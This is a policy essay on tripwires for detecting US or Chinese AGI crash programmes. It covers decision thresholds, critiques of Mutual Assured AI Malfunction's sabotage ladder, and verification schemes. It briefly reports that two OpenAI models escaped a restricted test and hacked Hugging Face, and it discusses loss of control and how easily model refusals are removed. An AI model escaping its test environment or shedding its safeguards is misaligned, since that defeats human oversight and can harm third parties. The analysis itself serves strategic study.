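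Li Yan, who directs technology and cyber security studies at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a state research institute, rejected the comparison with the Manhattan Project in *America's Genesis Mission* (2025). Li described that project as a secret wartime effort to solve a defined set of engineering problems and produce one weapon. Li argued that AI advances through constant changes in data, algorithms and computing power, and that talent and technology now cross borders too easily for one country to monopolise them.

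Li also doubted that Washington could complete the mission. The administration had cut federal research funding while announcing a project that needed years of steady funding. An ageing electricity grid would have to support energy-intensive computing, and agencies, universities and competing companies would have to share data they would rather keep. These doubts are partly about net capability, not intent.

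Although the order named no country, Li thought its urgency was clearly directed at China. An observer can thus see a rival's programme as hostile without seeing it as a crash programme. Li's article is a published opinion aimed partly at foreign readers, so it may not match what Chinese officials hear in private.

Other Chinese writers find AGI where the American text does not clearly mention it. An article in China-US Focus describes a 2019 executive order on "American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence" as reinforcing a strategy of leadership in AGI. It then treats Stargate, a huge data-centre venture for OpenAI, as the cornerstone of a January 2025 order on AI infrastructure. Johnson similarly found AGI in Xi's 2018 speech. Both analysts read a later interest in AGI into an older policy for AI in general.

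Statements by American companies are harder to dismiss. OpenAI's Sam Altman has set 2028 as a target for fully automated AI that builds its own successor. Anthropic describes Chinese leadership in AI as one of the greatest threats to a successful transition to powerful AI. In August 2026 the Chinese business outlet Yicai Global said in *How Far Are We From Artificial Superintelligence?* that the world's leading companies were already shifting their attention from AGI to superintelligence. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that important members of the Biden administration became more worried about AGI after ChatGPT's release.

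Companies also back these statements with money. Brookings puts the AI spending that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft have announced for 2026 at $650 billion, more than 20 times the yearly average of the Bank of China's programme. Much of this money buys data centres with ordinary commercial uses, but the spending shows that the companies are willing to build on a scale no Chinese company has matched.

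Beijing could see the danger as the US government directing its AI companies too little, rather than as a government plot. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a restricted test and hacked into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. *Who Takes the Blame if AI Gets Out of Control?* (Zhong, 2026), a commentary on Qiushi's website, used the incident to criticise the United States for letting the market lead and paying too little attention to safety.

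The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and AI companies signed on 29 September 2026, could ease or deepen such worries. Reuters reported in December that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. A Chinese reader could see this as a voluntary pledge to run AI more safely or, more suspiciously, as a way for officials to get a closer view of the most advanced models. The accord would be much better evidence of a crash programme if it let the government decide what companies train or who may use the results.

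American policy research can alarm Beijing too. CNAS advises Washington to rehearse how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, and to prepare to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first. These are proposals from a think tank, and the same report recommends diplomatic channels with China. But American analysts routinely quote Chinese scholars as evidence of Beijing's thinking, and Chinese analysts could quote CNAS as evidence of Washington's.

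On this evidence, a careful analyst in Beijing would probably conclude that American companies are racing with their government's encouragement but not under its control. If a private laboratory reached AGI first, China might face much the same danger as if a government laboratory had done so, but a tripwire defined by state direction, such as an American Manhattan Project, would not have tripped. China would therefore need a separate capability tripwire for the companies.

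### Sorting the signs

The table sorts the main signs by how far each binds the government or company behind it, from speeches to costly steps.

| Sign | Kind | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| China's 2017 plan | Plan | Interest in more general AI, under an ambiguous term |
| BIGAI, 2020 | Costly step, but small | State support for AGI research |
| Politburo's use of the term, 2023 | Speech | Leaders' interest in general models after ChatGPT |
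| Bank of China support, 2025 | Costly step | Backing for the whole AI industry |
| AI Plus, 2025 | Plan | Wide use of AI |
| Limits on H200 imports | Costly step | Self-sufficiency ahead of speed |
| 15th Five-Year Plan, 2026 | Plan | AGI as a research goal of its own |
| Chinese laboratory leaders' statements | Speech | Company ambitions |
| Qiushi article, 2026 | Speech | Concern about losing control of AI |
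| US commission's proposal, 2024 | Speech | Support for a race among some advisers |
| Genesis Mission, 2025 | Plan | State-led use of AI in science |
| US companies' statements | Speech | Company ambitions |
| US companies' data centres | Costly step, by companies | A commercial race, with or without AGI |
| White House accord, 2026 | Plan, with voluntary pledges | Closer ties between state and companies |

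The costly steps in the table are small, useful for many purposes, or taken by private companies. The import limits are the clearest exception, and they are evidence against a Chinese crash programme. An analyst who gave every row equal weight would conclude that both countries are racing, because speeches and plans are much more common than costly steps.

Follow-up documents to the Five-Year Plan could give an early indication of which reading of China is right. If Johnson is right, ministries should soon assign a budget, a deadline and a responsible institution to the exploration of AGI. The sceptics would expect the next funding rounds to list AGI alongside other fashionable technologies again and to fund small clusters. According to ChinaTalk, a stronger sign would be a sharp centralisation of resources together with a change of tone in public statements. Moving Horinger's chips from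 paying customers to one state laboratory would count as such centralisation.

Testing CSET's reading requires different evidence, because under that reading there would be several smaller programmes. Analysts could check whether the state keeps funding brain-inspired or embodied research after companies have lost interest in its products. Continued funding would suggest that officials value the research as a route to AGI. If the funding ended when robot sales did, the commercial explanation would be more plausible.

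China's import policy would help distinguish a short race from a long one. If Beijing dropped its limits on H200s and directed the new chips to a single training site, it would give up some protection for its own chipmakers to gain speed. If it kept the limits while Chinese chips remained scarce, AGI within a year or two would probably not be its first priority.

The Qiushi warning will be easier to interpret once officials act on it or ignore it. China has delayed its own companies before. Baidu showed its chatbot ERNIE in March 2023 but had to wait months for new rules and a licence before releasing it to the public. Requiring a similar licence for models that train their successors would show that the fear of losing control had begun to outweigh the desire for speed. A new state laboratory devoted to self-improving AI would suggest that speed still mattered more.

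For the United States, the most informative change would be in who directs frontier AI development. Federal money for a single government-run frontier laboratory would support the Manhattan Project reading, as would a law letting officials take chips or researchers from private companies. If Congress funded only the scientific work of the Genesis Mission and left OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to choose their own training runs, Li's conclusion would stand.

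## Combining the two kinds and deciding when to act

After weighing all the signs, an analyst may estimate a 10 or 40 per cent chance that a rival has begun a crash programme. Whether that is enough to act on depends on the action. A government can send a diplomatic query on a weak suspicion, because a mistaken query does little harm, but a mistaken attack on a rival's data centres could start a war. Anyone designing a tripwire should therefore choose the response first and then work out how much evidence it needs.

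### How sure a government needs to be

Let *p* be the probability that the rival has a crash programme. Let *F* be the cost of acting on a false alarm, and *M* the loss that acting would avert if the programme were real. A government that acts has an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*F*, because there may be no programme. A government that does nothing has an expected loss of *pM*, because there may be one that it could have stopped. Acting is the better choice when

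*pM* > (1 − *p*)*F*

which is the same as

*p* > *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*)

The threshold can differ widely between actions, as two invented cases show. Suppose that a mistaken diplomatic query causes 1 unit of harm and a justified one averts 50, because it sometimes leads the rival to explain itself or slow down. The government should send the query if *p* is above 1 ÷ 51, or about 2 per cent. Now suppose that a mistaken attack causes 1,000 units of harm and a justified one averts 1,500. The threshold is then 1,000 ÷ 2,500, or 40 per cent. It is higher because a mistaken attack does 1,000 times as much harm as a mistaken query, while a justified attack averts only 30 times as much as a justified query.

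*M* is easy to overestimate. It covers only the harm that the response would prevent, minus any harm the response does even when the alarm is correct. If the attack only delayed the rival by a few months, *M* might be 500 instead of 1,500, and the threshold would rise to 67 per cent. If the rival's retaliation would do more damage than the attack prevented, *M* would be negative and no probability could justify attacking.

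Nobody can measure these quantities precisely, but only their ratio matters, and officials can debate it before a crisis. For example, someone who would attack at a probability of 10 per cent must believe that *M* is nine times *F*, and colleagues can ask them to justify that belief.

The rule also assumes that the government must decide now. Suppose that *p* is 45 per cent and that a source could settle the question within a month, by which time an attack would avert 1,400 units instead of 1,500. Attacking now has an expected gain of 0.45 × 1,500 − 0.55 × 1,000, or 125. Waiting, and attacking only if the programme proves real, has an expected gain of 0.45 × 1,400, or 630. Waiting keeps this advantage unless the danger grows very quickly or better evidence is unlikely to arrive.

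### Four rules for two tripwires

A government with one capability tripwire and one intent tripwire can raise an alarm when the first trips, when the second trips, when either trips, or only when both do. To compare these rules, imagine 1,000 yearly assessments of foreign AI programmes, 50 of which concern real crash programmes. The capability tripwire trips in 95 per cent of the real cases, but also in 40 per cent of the other 950, because companies build large data centres for customers. The intent tripwire trips in 60 per cent of the real cases and 10 per cent of the others. These figures are invented, and for now the two tripwires are independent, meaning that within each group, whether one trips does not affect the chance that the other does.

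| Alarm when | Real programmes caught | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability trips | 47.5 | 380 | 11% |
| Intent trips | 30 | 95 | 24% |
| Either trips | 49 | 437 | 10% |
| Both trip | 28.5 | 38 | 43% |

Some counts include half a case because they are averages. In the last row, both tripwires trip in 57 per cent (0.95 × 0.60) of the 50 real cases and in 4 per cent (0.40 × 0.10) of the other 950.

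A capability tripwire that catches 95 per cent of crash programmes still produces about eight false alarms for every real one. Ordinary programmes outnumber crash programmes by 19 to 1, so even a moderate rate of false trips has this effect. Requiring both the capability and intent tripwires to trip removes nine-tenths of those false alarms, but it also misses 21 or 22 of the 50 crash programmes.

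Most of the missed programmes still trip one of the tripwires, and in 19 of them only the capability tripwire has tripped. The chance of a crash programme is about 5 per cent when only the capability tripwire trips and nearly 3 per cent when only the intent tripwire does. Both figures are above the 2 per cent needed for a diplomatic query. A government can therefore make a query when either tripwire trips and consider severe measures only when both do. If neither trips, the chance is about 0.2 per cent, which is too low to justify even a query.

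When both tripwires have been tripped, the chance is 43 per cent, just above the 40 per cent threshold for an attack, but an attack may still not be the best choice. Suppose the government could instead cut off the rival's supply of chips, causing a loss of 50 units if it is mistaken and averting a loss of 450 if it is right. At 43 per cent, the expected gain is 165 units from the embargo and 75 from the attack. The attack is better only above 47.5 per cent. A government that has prepared good intermediate responses therefore needs stronger evidence before it has reason to use force.

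The results also depend on how common crash programmes are. If only 5 of the 1,000 assessments concerned a real one, an alarm from both tripwires would be right 7 per cent of the time. Since nobody knows the frequency, analysts should calculate the result for several values and tell decision-makers which values would change the recommended response.

An agency need not run both tripwires in every case. It could count chips and megawatts everywhere and use its scarce interpreters, informants and interception capacity only in the 427 or 428 cases that trip the capability tripwire. It would catch the same 28 or 29 programmes as if it ran both tripwires in every case, with less than half the work on intent.

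### When both tripwires depend on one source

The figure of 43 per cent holds only if the tripwires fail independently. Suppose a defector reports both a hidden site with 200,000 chips and a secret order to reach superintelligence first. If the defector is lying, the same lie trips both the capability tripwire and the intent tripwire.

In the extreme case, the capability tripwire trips every time the intent tripwire does, so requiring both is the same as watching intent alone. The alarm catches 30 real programmes and produces 95 false alarms, so it is right 24 per cent of the time. If the overlap is halfway between this extreme and independence, the alarm is right about 31 per cent of the time. Neither figure would justify the attack in the example, although an official who saw both tripwires trip might think the evidence had doubled.

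Even when two tripwires don't share an informant, an analyst's belief that a rival is racing can influence both results. A single event can also count twice, as when a huge new cluster trips a capability tripwire on computing power and a commitment tripwire on spending. Before combining two results, someone should set aside the source or assumption behind one and check whether the other would still have tripped.

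### Testing the rules on MAIM

The best-known proposal for attaching a severe response to an AI tripwire is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that states will sabotage a rival's bid for sole dominance before it succeeds, and that the expectation of sabotage can deter the attempt. States fear that the rival might either control a superintelligence and be able to dictate to everyone else, or lose control of one and endanger everyone, itself included.

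They arrange the possible responses on a ladder. A state would start with espionage, then secretly corrupt training runs or make chips fail more often. It would then move to open cyberattacks on data centres and power plants, then physical strikes on them, and finally wider hostilities. The ladder ranks the responses by severity but does not specify how sure a government should be before taking each step. By the rule above, every step needs its own threshold, because a mistaken response does more harm the more severe it is.

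#### A capability red line for a fear about dominance

The suggested red line is fully autonomous AI research, which Hendrycks and colleagues call an intelligence recursion. Today, AI only assists with research. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher that works 100 times as fast as a person. Even if these copies sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of AI development would take a year. They prefer this kind of test to an AGI threshold, which they consider too vague, and they also name expert-level virology and highly sophisticated cyberattack as capabilities to watch.

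Automated research is mainly a capability tripwire because it concerns what a programme's AI systems can do and are doing, not whether the programme aims for dominance. A company may automate its research merely to save money. On the invented figures, a state that attacked whenever its capability tripwire tripped would be right 11 per cent of the time.

A defender of MAIM could reply that this way of counting is wrong. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) point out in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, that Russia would not be reassured by an American promise to use superintelligence peacefully. If superintelligence brings overwhelming power, its owner's present aims matter little, because the owner could change them later and nobody could stop it. A project could also lose control of an AI system without having any hostile aim. On this view, a commercial project about to produce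 superintelligence would be a real danger, and an alarm about it would be correct.

The argument is sound if automated research would soon lead to superintelligence and the attacker can tell that it is under way. It is stronger when the danger is loss of control than when it is a rival's dominance, because a rival might be willing to share control or accept limits. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves want states to distinguish destabilising projects from data centres that serve consumers. A government could combine evidence of automated research with a commitment tripwire, such as a state takeover of the laboratory or a refusal to let anyone else see its results, before considering anything beyond espionage.

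#### Seven conditions for deterrence

In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis tests the proposal against deterrence theory. Abecassis works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that campaigns for an international halt to frontier AI. The paper lists seven conditions that a deterrent has to meet and finds that the proposal has problems with nearly all of them.

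| Condition | Problem for MAIM |
|---|---|
| A state cannot take the unwanted action without crossing the red line | It could advance in steps too small to count as a crossing |
| The deterrer can monitor the line | Progress is hard to predict even for the developers |
| The deterrer can communicate the line clearly | *Superintelligence Strategy* does not define it precisely |
| The deterrer is believably able to act | Sabotage would probably delay a project without stopping it |
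| The deterrer is believably willing to act | Open attacks risk diplomatic damage and escalation |
| The threatened harm exceeds the possible gain | A delay seems small beside the prize of global dominance |
| The deterred state responds to costs and benefits | Fear or ambition may lead it to take unusual risks |

The first problem is that progress is gradual. AI already helps researchers, and Abecassis expects the resulting speed-up to grow smoothly. If AI does 80 per cent of a programme's research this spring and 85 per cent in the autumn, a rival has no obvious day on which to act. A developer can also get closer to automated research without aiming for it, since a model trained to be better at programming will probably be better at AI research too. The model's abilities can improve further after training, when developers give it better tools.

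The warning would also come late. According to Abecassis, by the time a fleet of AI systems is running research unaided, little may separate acceptable use from a decisive weapon. Barnett and Scher (2025) argue in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that states must be able to detect and respond to a dangerous project before it can break out, or secretly advance beyond the permitted level. If a government needed two months to detect automated research, one to confirm and debate it, and one to carry out sabotage, it could stop a breakout that took a year but not one that took three months.

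Abecassis's third objection is that the case for inspections is circular. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to give states the leverage to demand inspections. But a state cannot credibly threaten to punish a crossing it cannot see, and it may need inspections to see one. The state could instead threaten something unrelated to dangerous AI, such as ordinary industry, but that would look like blackmail and the rival would have good reason to resist.

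The problem is less circular than Abecassis suggests, because states already have some information without inspections. Espionage, satellite images and published models could raise enough suspicion to justify a demand for access, backed by a modest penalty such as an embargo. The objection applies fully to missile strikes, which would need much better information than those sources are likely to provide, partly because of the observability problems Arnold raised in AI Frontiers.

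The fourth condition affects the size of *M*. Developers track a model's performance closely during training and can return to an earlier saved version if something goes wrong. Abecassis notes that even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In war games on AI competition that Abecassis had seen, sabotage slowed both sides but stopped neither. If that is realistic, *M* is much smaller than the full harm of a rival's superintelligence, and the probability needed to justify an attack is higher.

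Abecassis would draw the red lines earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres. Outsiders can observe both more easily, and states would have more time to react. If a state used such an early line unilaterally as a tripwire for a bid for dominance, it would get many false alarms, because every large cloud company would cross it. Under an agreement that set the same limit for everyone, an oversized cluster would be a breach whatever its purpose, so monitors would not have to guess at intent. Abecassis acknowledges that everyone would then have to wait for some of the benefits of advanced AI.

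Barnett and Scher add that states could gain information by allowing each other more monitoring, as parties to the Treaty on Open Skies did with reconnaissance flights. States could also gain time by dismantling data centres and chip plants to slow breakout, much as the naval powers scrapped warships under the Washington treaty of 1922.

#### Would a state carry out the threat?

Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, breaks the prediction that MAIM will restrain the United States into three premises and gives each a probability:

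- China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (about 70 per cent).
- If so, China takes action that delays American AI by at least six months (about 60 per cent).
- If so, the United States backs down instead of risking a world war (about 60 per cent).

Multiplying the three estimates gives about 25 per cent. The result falls to 15 per cent if each estimate is ten points lower and rises to 39 per cent if each is ten points higher. The estimates are one analyst's judgements. Delaney also notes that China would be less likely to attack if it expected strong American retaliation. The breakdown is still useful because it separates a question about Chinese beliefs from two about what each government would do under pressure.

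The means of attack can make a mistake more harmful. According to Delaney, China's long-range missiles apparently cannot strike the United States in a way that Washington would know to be non-nuclear. A strike on a data centre could therefore look like the start of a nuclear war, which would increase *F* and, even if the alarm was correct, reduce *M*.

The American policy research organisation RAND has published several studies of preventive attacks, in which a state strikes to stop a rival from growing stronger. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, asks whether a race to AGI would tempt states into such attacks. A version titled *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* examines three scenarios and finds that the overall probability of war is low. It also finds that a state is more likely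 to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one.

That finding complicates MAIM, which mostly concerns the state that is behind. If the finding is right, the laggard needs a tripwire on the leader's plans to use force after AGI arrives, as well as one on the leader's progress towards AGI. The leader would have to guard against false alarms when a laggard is catching up for commercial reasons.

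In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, Karl Mueller argues that leaders' beliefs about AGI matter more for stability than the actual rate of progress. A government could attack because it wrongly thought a rival was weeks from dominance, or do nothing about a real danger because it expected to catch up. Mueller suggests that China might let the United States reach AGI first and concentrate on stealing the results and applying them better, in which case attacking American data centres would destroy what it hoped to copy.

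Retaliating in kind may not deter a laggard either. Mueller compares the exchange to giving up a rook for an opponent's queen, since a state that is losing the race has less AI infrastructure to lose. A threat of something worse may be hard to believe, and a covert attacker may hope to go unidentified.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war over a nuclear-armed rival's apparently harmless computing. They think an attack would become much more likely if the rival's AI were visibly improving itself in a rapid cycle. This makes tripwires hard to set, because a cabinet would have the least time to act on the evidence most likely to persuade it.

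#### How large the averted loss is

Much of the argument over MAIM depends on the size of *M*. Suppose a government believes a rival's superintelligence would end its own existence as a state and sets *M* at 99,000 units, with *F* still at 1,000. Its threshold for attack is then 1 per cent. On the invented figures, a capability tripwire tripping alone would justify an attack, and about 19 in 20 such attacks would be mistakes. A rival that reasoned the same way would be just as ready to attack.

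Mazarr worries about this outcome in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, quoting an earlier commentary he wrote with Iskander Rehman and Mueller that warned of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". He thinks that intelligence on a rival's progress could hardly be reliable enough to justify a war, partly because there is no obvious threshold at which to launch one. He also expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, unevenly across fields, so that no single moment would offer total dominance.

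James Fearon reaches a similar conclusion from nuclear strategy in his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues. To disarm a nuclear power, an attacker would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers and hidden weapons all at once, in an operation with thousands of uncertain steps that nobody could rehearse. Fearon doubts that AGI could make any leader confident of success. A laggard whose nuclear deterrent would survive has less to fear from falling behind, so *M* is smaller and the threshold for attack is higher. The argument is weaker when the danger is loss of control, since nuclear weapons might not deter an uncontrolled AI.

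A government can also reduce *M* deliberately. Mazarr recommends protecting critical infrastructure, improving cyber security, preparing society to recover from disruption, and having both countries formally promise not to attack each other's AI. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) likewise advise the United States to prepare for strategic disaster on any path to AGI, without trying to win the race or slow it down. A country that can withstand a rival's breakthrough loses less by waiting, so it can ask for better evidence before it acts.

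#### The case for vague red lines

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that critics blame MAIM for dangers that any race to superintelligence would create. Poor observation and sudden breakthroughs would tempt states to attack whether or not anyone had proposed a ladder of responses, and a ladder at least gives them other steps to take before bombing. They also reject the claim that a recursion would be too quick to stop, writing that most projections put the time from automated research to superintelligence at months to years. If they are right, waiting for better evidence remains valuable. If the process took days, states would need the earlier red lines that Abecassis prefers, and Hendrycks and Khoja accept that inspections could help enforce them.

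In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Delaney and Wildeford doubted that MAIM would work the way nuclear deterrence does, partly because a state might not know who had attacked it. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM relies on sabotage before the danger matures, not on retaliation afterwards, so a project can be at risk of sabotage even if nobody identifies the saboteur.

They also deny that deterrence needs a precise line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have not defined "sufficiently", and no rival has tested the limit. Delaney adds that Russia does not know exactly which incursion would lead a NATO country to shoot down its aircraft, but the uncertainty still restrains it. Mueller points out that an opponent can safely go right up to an exact line, as Iran did with Israel's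 red line on enriched uranium.

These examples give good reason not to publish an exact number, though the absence of attacks on a power grid is weak evidence that deterrence worked, since rivals may not have wanted to attack it. The government making the threat still needs an exact internal threshold and response, because a tripwire that is vague to its own officials would defeat its purpose. Those officials can agree on both privately and tell the rival only which kinds of activity would alarm them.

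Two parts of the reply are less convincing. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that if talks fail, early acts of sabotage can signal to a rival that it has crossed a line. But *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends some forms of sabotage because they leave few signs of intrusion and can look like ordinary training faults. A rival that blames its own engineers for a failed run won't know it has been warned. Sabotage meant as a warning would have to be recognisable, which would make it more dangerous.

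They also argue that a rival which protected its data centres and refused to negotiate would confirm its "belligerent intentions". Refusing all inspection might be informative, but protection is a poor intent tripwire, because both a state that planned to dominate others and one that feared sabotage would protect their data centres. Mazarr recommends hiding, dispersing and hardening AI facilities to keep the peace. Once a rival has threatened sabotage, protection is about equally likely with or without a crash programme, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1.

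MAIM therefore works best as a set of graded responses. A government needs little evidence to justify espionage or demands for access, and automated research is a reasonable trigger for both. No combination of tripwires in the public record is reliable enough to justify physical attacks, unless a government considers the danger so great that it would accept being wrong most of the time.

### Keeping the list up to date

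Even a well-chosen tripwire becomes less reliable over time. Hendrycks and colleagues list setting escalation thresholds and adapting verification among the problems that need continual adjustment, because each attempted solution can create new difficulties. They do not describe how a government would organise this work, but four habits would cover most of it.

Every tripwire should have a review date, and compute thresholds need the most frequent reviews because computing power grows quickly. Intent tripwires also need a review after events such as a change of leader, the adoption of new official vocabulary, or a leak that reveals to the rival which signs foreigners are watching.

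A named dissenter should argue for the innocent explanation before any serious response. The dissenter needs the same raw evidence as the analysts who raised the alarm and should put the objection in writing for the cabinet. Such a post might have brought out the doubts of the KGB's officers in London. The post should rotate, since colleagues soon learn to discount someone who always disagrees.

The agency should also record every trip, the response and what analysts later learned. Suppose these records showed that the intent tripwire trips in 30 per cent of ordinary cases, not the assumed 10. An alarm from both tripwires would then be right only 20 per cent of the time, not 43, and any response that depended on the higher figure would need a new trigger. False alarms are easier to record than misses, because a hidden programme may stay hidden. When one is discovered, analysts should check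 the old data to see which tripwires did not trip.

Finally, officials should retire thresholds that no longer work and record why, so that their successors don't revive them. A tripwire can stop working because the sign has become common, because the rival has learned to suppress it, or because the planned response is no longer possible, as when a rival repairs the software flaw that a cyberattack depended on. If the government told the rival about the threshold, it should also say when it drops it. Otherwise the rival may keep avoiding an activity the government no longer objects to, or assume that anything short of the old threshold is still safe.

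## How a watched state can make its aims easier to read

A government with no hostile plans for AI still has a practical reason to convince its rivals of this. If a rival becomes suspicious enough to sabotage the government's data centres, the government suffers as much as if it had been guilty. To prevent this, it can take steps that a hostile government would avoid, or accept rules that let the rival check its conduct.

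### Why restraint is hard to prove

Patell and Guest consider the United States as the watched state. They define restraint as a decision not to threaten another country's survival, even after acquiring AI that would make this easy. The costs that make a threat believable (tied hands, sunk costs, instalment costs and reducible costs) do less to make a promise of restraint believable.

An example with invented numbers shows why sunk costs fail to reassure a rival. Suppose a state will gain overwhelming power from AI within a few years, and its rival will attack first unless it is reassured. The state would lose 80 units in the war. Using its new power against the rival would later gain an aggressive state 100 units and a restrained state nothing. To reassure the rival, a restrained state would give up as much as 80 units now, because it would avoid the war. An aggressive state would give up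 as much as 180, because it would also keep its chance to gain the 100 units later. The rival therefore learns nothing from the sacrifice, since an aggressive state would match whatever a restrained one gave up. Instalment costs fail for the same reason.

Tied hands are more promising because the state is penalised only if it breaks its word. If the penalty is 60 units, an aggressive state can promise restraint, wait, break the promise and still gain 40 units. If the penalty is more than 100, breaking the promise would leave it worse off. Both types of state would then make the promise and keep it, so the rival still wouldn't learn which type it faced but would no longer need to know.

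In the formal model, such a promise reveals a state's aims only in the unusual case where an aggressive state would rather go to war immediately than either break the promise later or leave its advantage unused. With these numbers, the penalty for breaking the promise would have to be at least 180 units.

Large penalties are hard to find. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the United States gained from it. Foreign governments usually punish a broken promise in later dealings, but a dominant state might no longer need those dealings. A penalty that looks huge today could look trivial to a country that AI had made far richer and stronger, which Patell and Guest call the power shift problem.

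They are more hopeful about realistic cases, in which a rival doubts that AI can bring such dominance, that the United States will get there first, or that it would abuse its position. Suppose a rival would attack if it thought the chance of an aggressive American plan was above 40 per cent, and its current estimate is 45 per cent. If aggressive governments would take a certain measure only 60 per cent as often as restrained ones, seeing the United States take it would lower the rival's estimate to about 33 per cent, which could prevent the attack even though the measure is too weak to prove restraint.

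### Rules for models, chips and officials

Patell and Guest propose writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents in which developers set out how an AI system should behave. Developers would then train their models to refuse to help with, for example, a disabling first strike. The United States promised to respect sovereignty when it signed the UN Charter, so the rule would extend that promise to AI. The rule would be harder to drop if any change to it required a public process and auditors recorded who could use model versions without it.

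However, training does not reliably make a model follow its specification, and refusals are easy to remove. A rival would also need to know that the model it inspected was the one in use and that no secret model existed elsewhere. Even an obedient model might help design a successor without the rule. Developers could try to make each model pass the rule on, but the same technique would let a government make bad rules permanent.

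Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees are proposed mechanisms on AI chips that would stop developers from giving a system certain abilities, so these limits would not depend on the model following instructions. The technology may need several more years of development. It also cannot easily separate dangerous research from useful research, because a model that is good at physics or biology in general could help invent a weapon that nobody had thought to forbid.

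The institutional proposals are less ambitious but easier to start. The president could appoint military leaders with a record of caution about using force. The Pentagon could bar weapons developed with AI from the most secretive kind of special access programme, so that more members of Congress would know about them. Congress could require the president to consult it before a first strike.

The wording of such a law would matter. An earlier bill on war powers, which did not pass, covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, so it might not have covered a first strike by automated weapons, which could involve no soldiers and be over in an hour. Covert action is another gap, because the president can delay telling Congress about it, possibly indefinitely.

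Foreign governments could check whether Congress had passed these measures, but not whether a future president would obey them. China would find the institutional measures harder to copy because it has no independent legislature or courts to hold its leaders to a promise. Reassurance can also backfire. If the Pentagon suddenly published strict rules for weapons invented by AI, a rival might conclude that such weapons were close.

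#### More speculative guarantees

Patell and Guest also discuss stronger measures, far outside current policy. The United States could place many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If the United States attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy them. This is a reducible cost, because a state that keeps its promise can go on using its chips. However, an aggressive state might recapture the chips by force or no longer need them.

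Another idea is the active shield, a weapon built so that it can fire only after an attack on its owner. The owner might fool the weapon's sensors by faking an attack to unlock it, and a rival might hide a real attack from them to keep it locked. A weapon that shuts down outside a permitted area would be easier to trust, since it only has to determine its own position. Active shields would also have to make up a large share of the arsenal, or the owner could attack with its other weapons.

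A state could instead set up a system that automatically damages its own assets if it strikes first, for example by cutting the power to its military data centres. Similarly, under the 2015 Iran deal, a complaint of serious non-compliance would bring back UN sanctions unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. The danger is that a rival could forge the trigger and switch off the data centres whenever it liked.

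### Monitoring by agreement

All these measures require a rival to predict how a government will behave after its power has grown. An agreement can give the rival the easier task of checking whether the government followed a rule that both sides accepted. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) examines a deliberately demanding example, in which the United States and China would each have to declare in advance any training run above a set number of operations on the chips covered by the agreement, and accept monitoring of that run.

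National law would require AI laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large computing clusters to keep records of chip use that nobody could alter without leaving a trace. They would report a limited set of these records to a technical secretariat run jointly by the two countries, which would compare them with chip inventories and other evidence. If the records did not match, the secretariat could ask for managed access, a visit under agreed limits. The governments would decide beforehand what counted as a serious breach and what would follow.

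Daley does not propose a number for the threshold. If it were 10²⁷ operations, Colossus 2 could reach it in about 15 days on the earlier central estimate, while Horinger, with about 7 per cent of the capacity, would need about seven months. American companies would therefore have to declare far more runs than Chinese ones, at least at first. Without daily records, it would also be hard to catch a hidden run at the largest American site before it crossed the threshold.

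#### What an undeclared run would reveal

Without an agreement, observers can infer little about intent from a large training run. If an agreement requires companies to declare such runs, a company that only wants a better product can declare its run and proceed. Hiding the run would put the company in breach of national law and its government in breach of the agreement, so secrecy would require a stronger motive than wanting a better product.

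Suppose that in a given year half of all crash programmes would include an undeclared run, while only 2 per cent of other programmes would, because of carelessness, commercial secrecy or a dispute over how to count a run split between sites. Finding an undeclared run would then have a likelihood ratio of 25, enough to raise the estimated probability of a crash programme from 10 per cent to about 74 per cent. In the earlier example, a very large cluster raised it from 10 per cent to only 14 per cent.

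The figures are invented, and they assume that the secretariat never mistakes a legal run for a forbidden one. If it found only half of the undeclared runs, each discovery would be just as informative, but a year without one would lower the estimate only to 7.8 per cent, compared with 5.4 per cent if monitoring caught everything.

The government's response to a discovery would be further evidence of whether the state was involved. If a company had hidden the run from its own government, officials could open the site, hand over the records and punish the company. Repeated refusals of access would make state involvement more likely, though a government might also refuse because the site was used for unrelated military work.

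The agreement would limit secrecy but not ambition, so a government could declare every run in a crash programme without breaking any rule. Its rival would know how large the programme was but would have to judge its purpose from other evidence, such as who controlled the laboratory. A government could also comply until it was far ahead and then withdraw, but the withdrawal would be visible, so an analyst could set a tripwire on it.

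Daley assumes that both governments care more about avoiding surprise than about hiding their progress. This is plausible if each expects the other to catch up eventually. But if a small lead could bring lasting dominance, the leading country would be worse off giving warning and would probably refuse to take part. The two countries also could not manage alone, because other states host relevant chips and cloud services.

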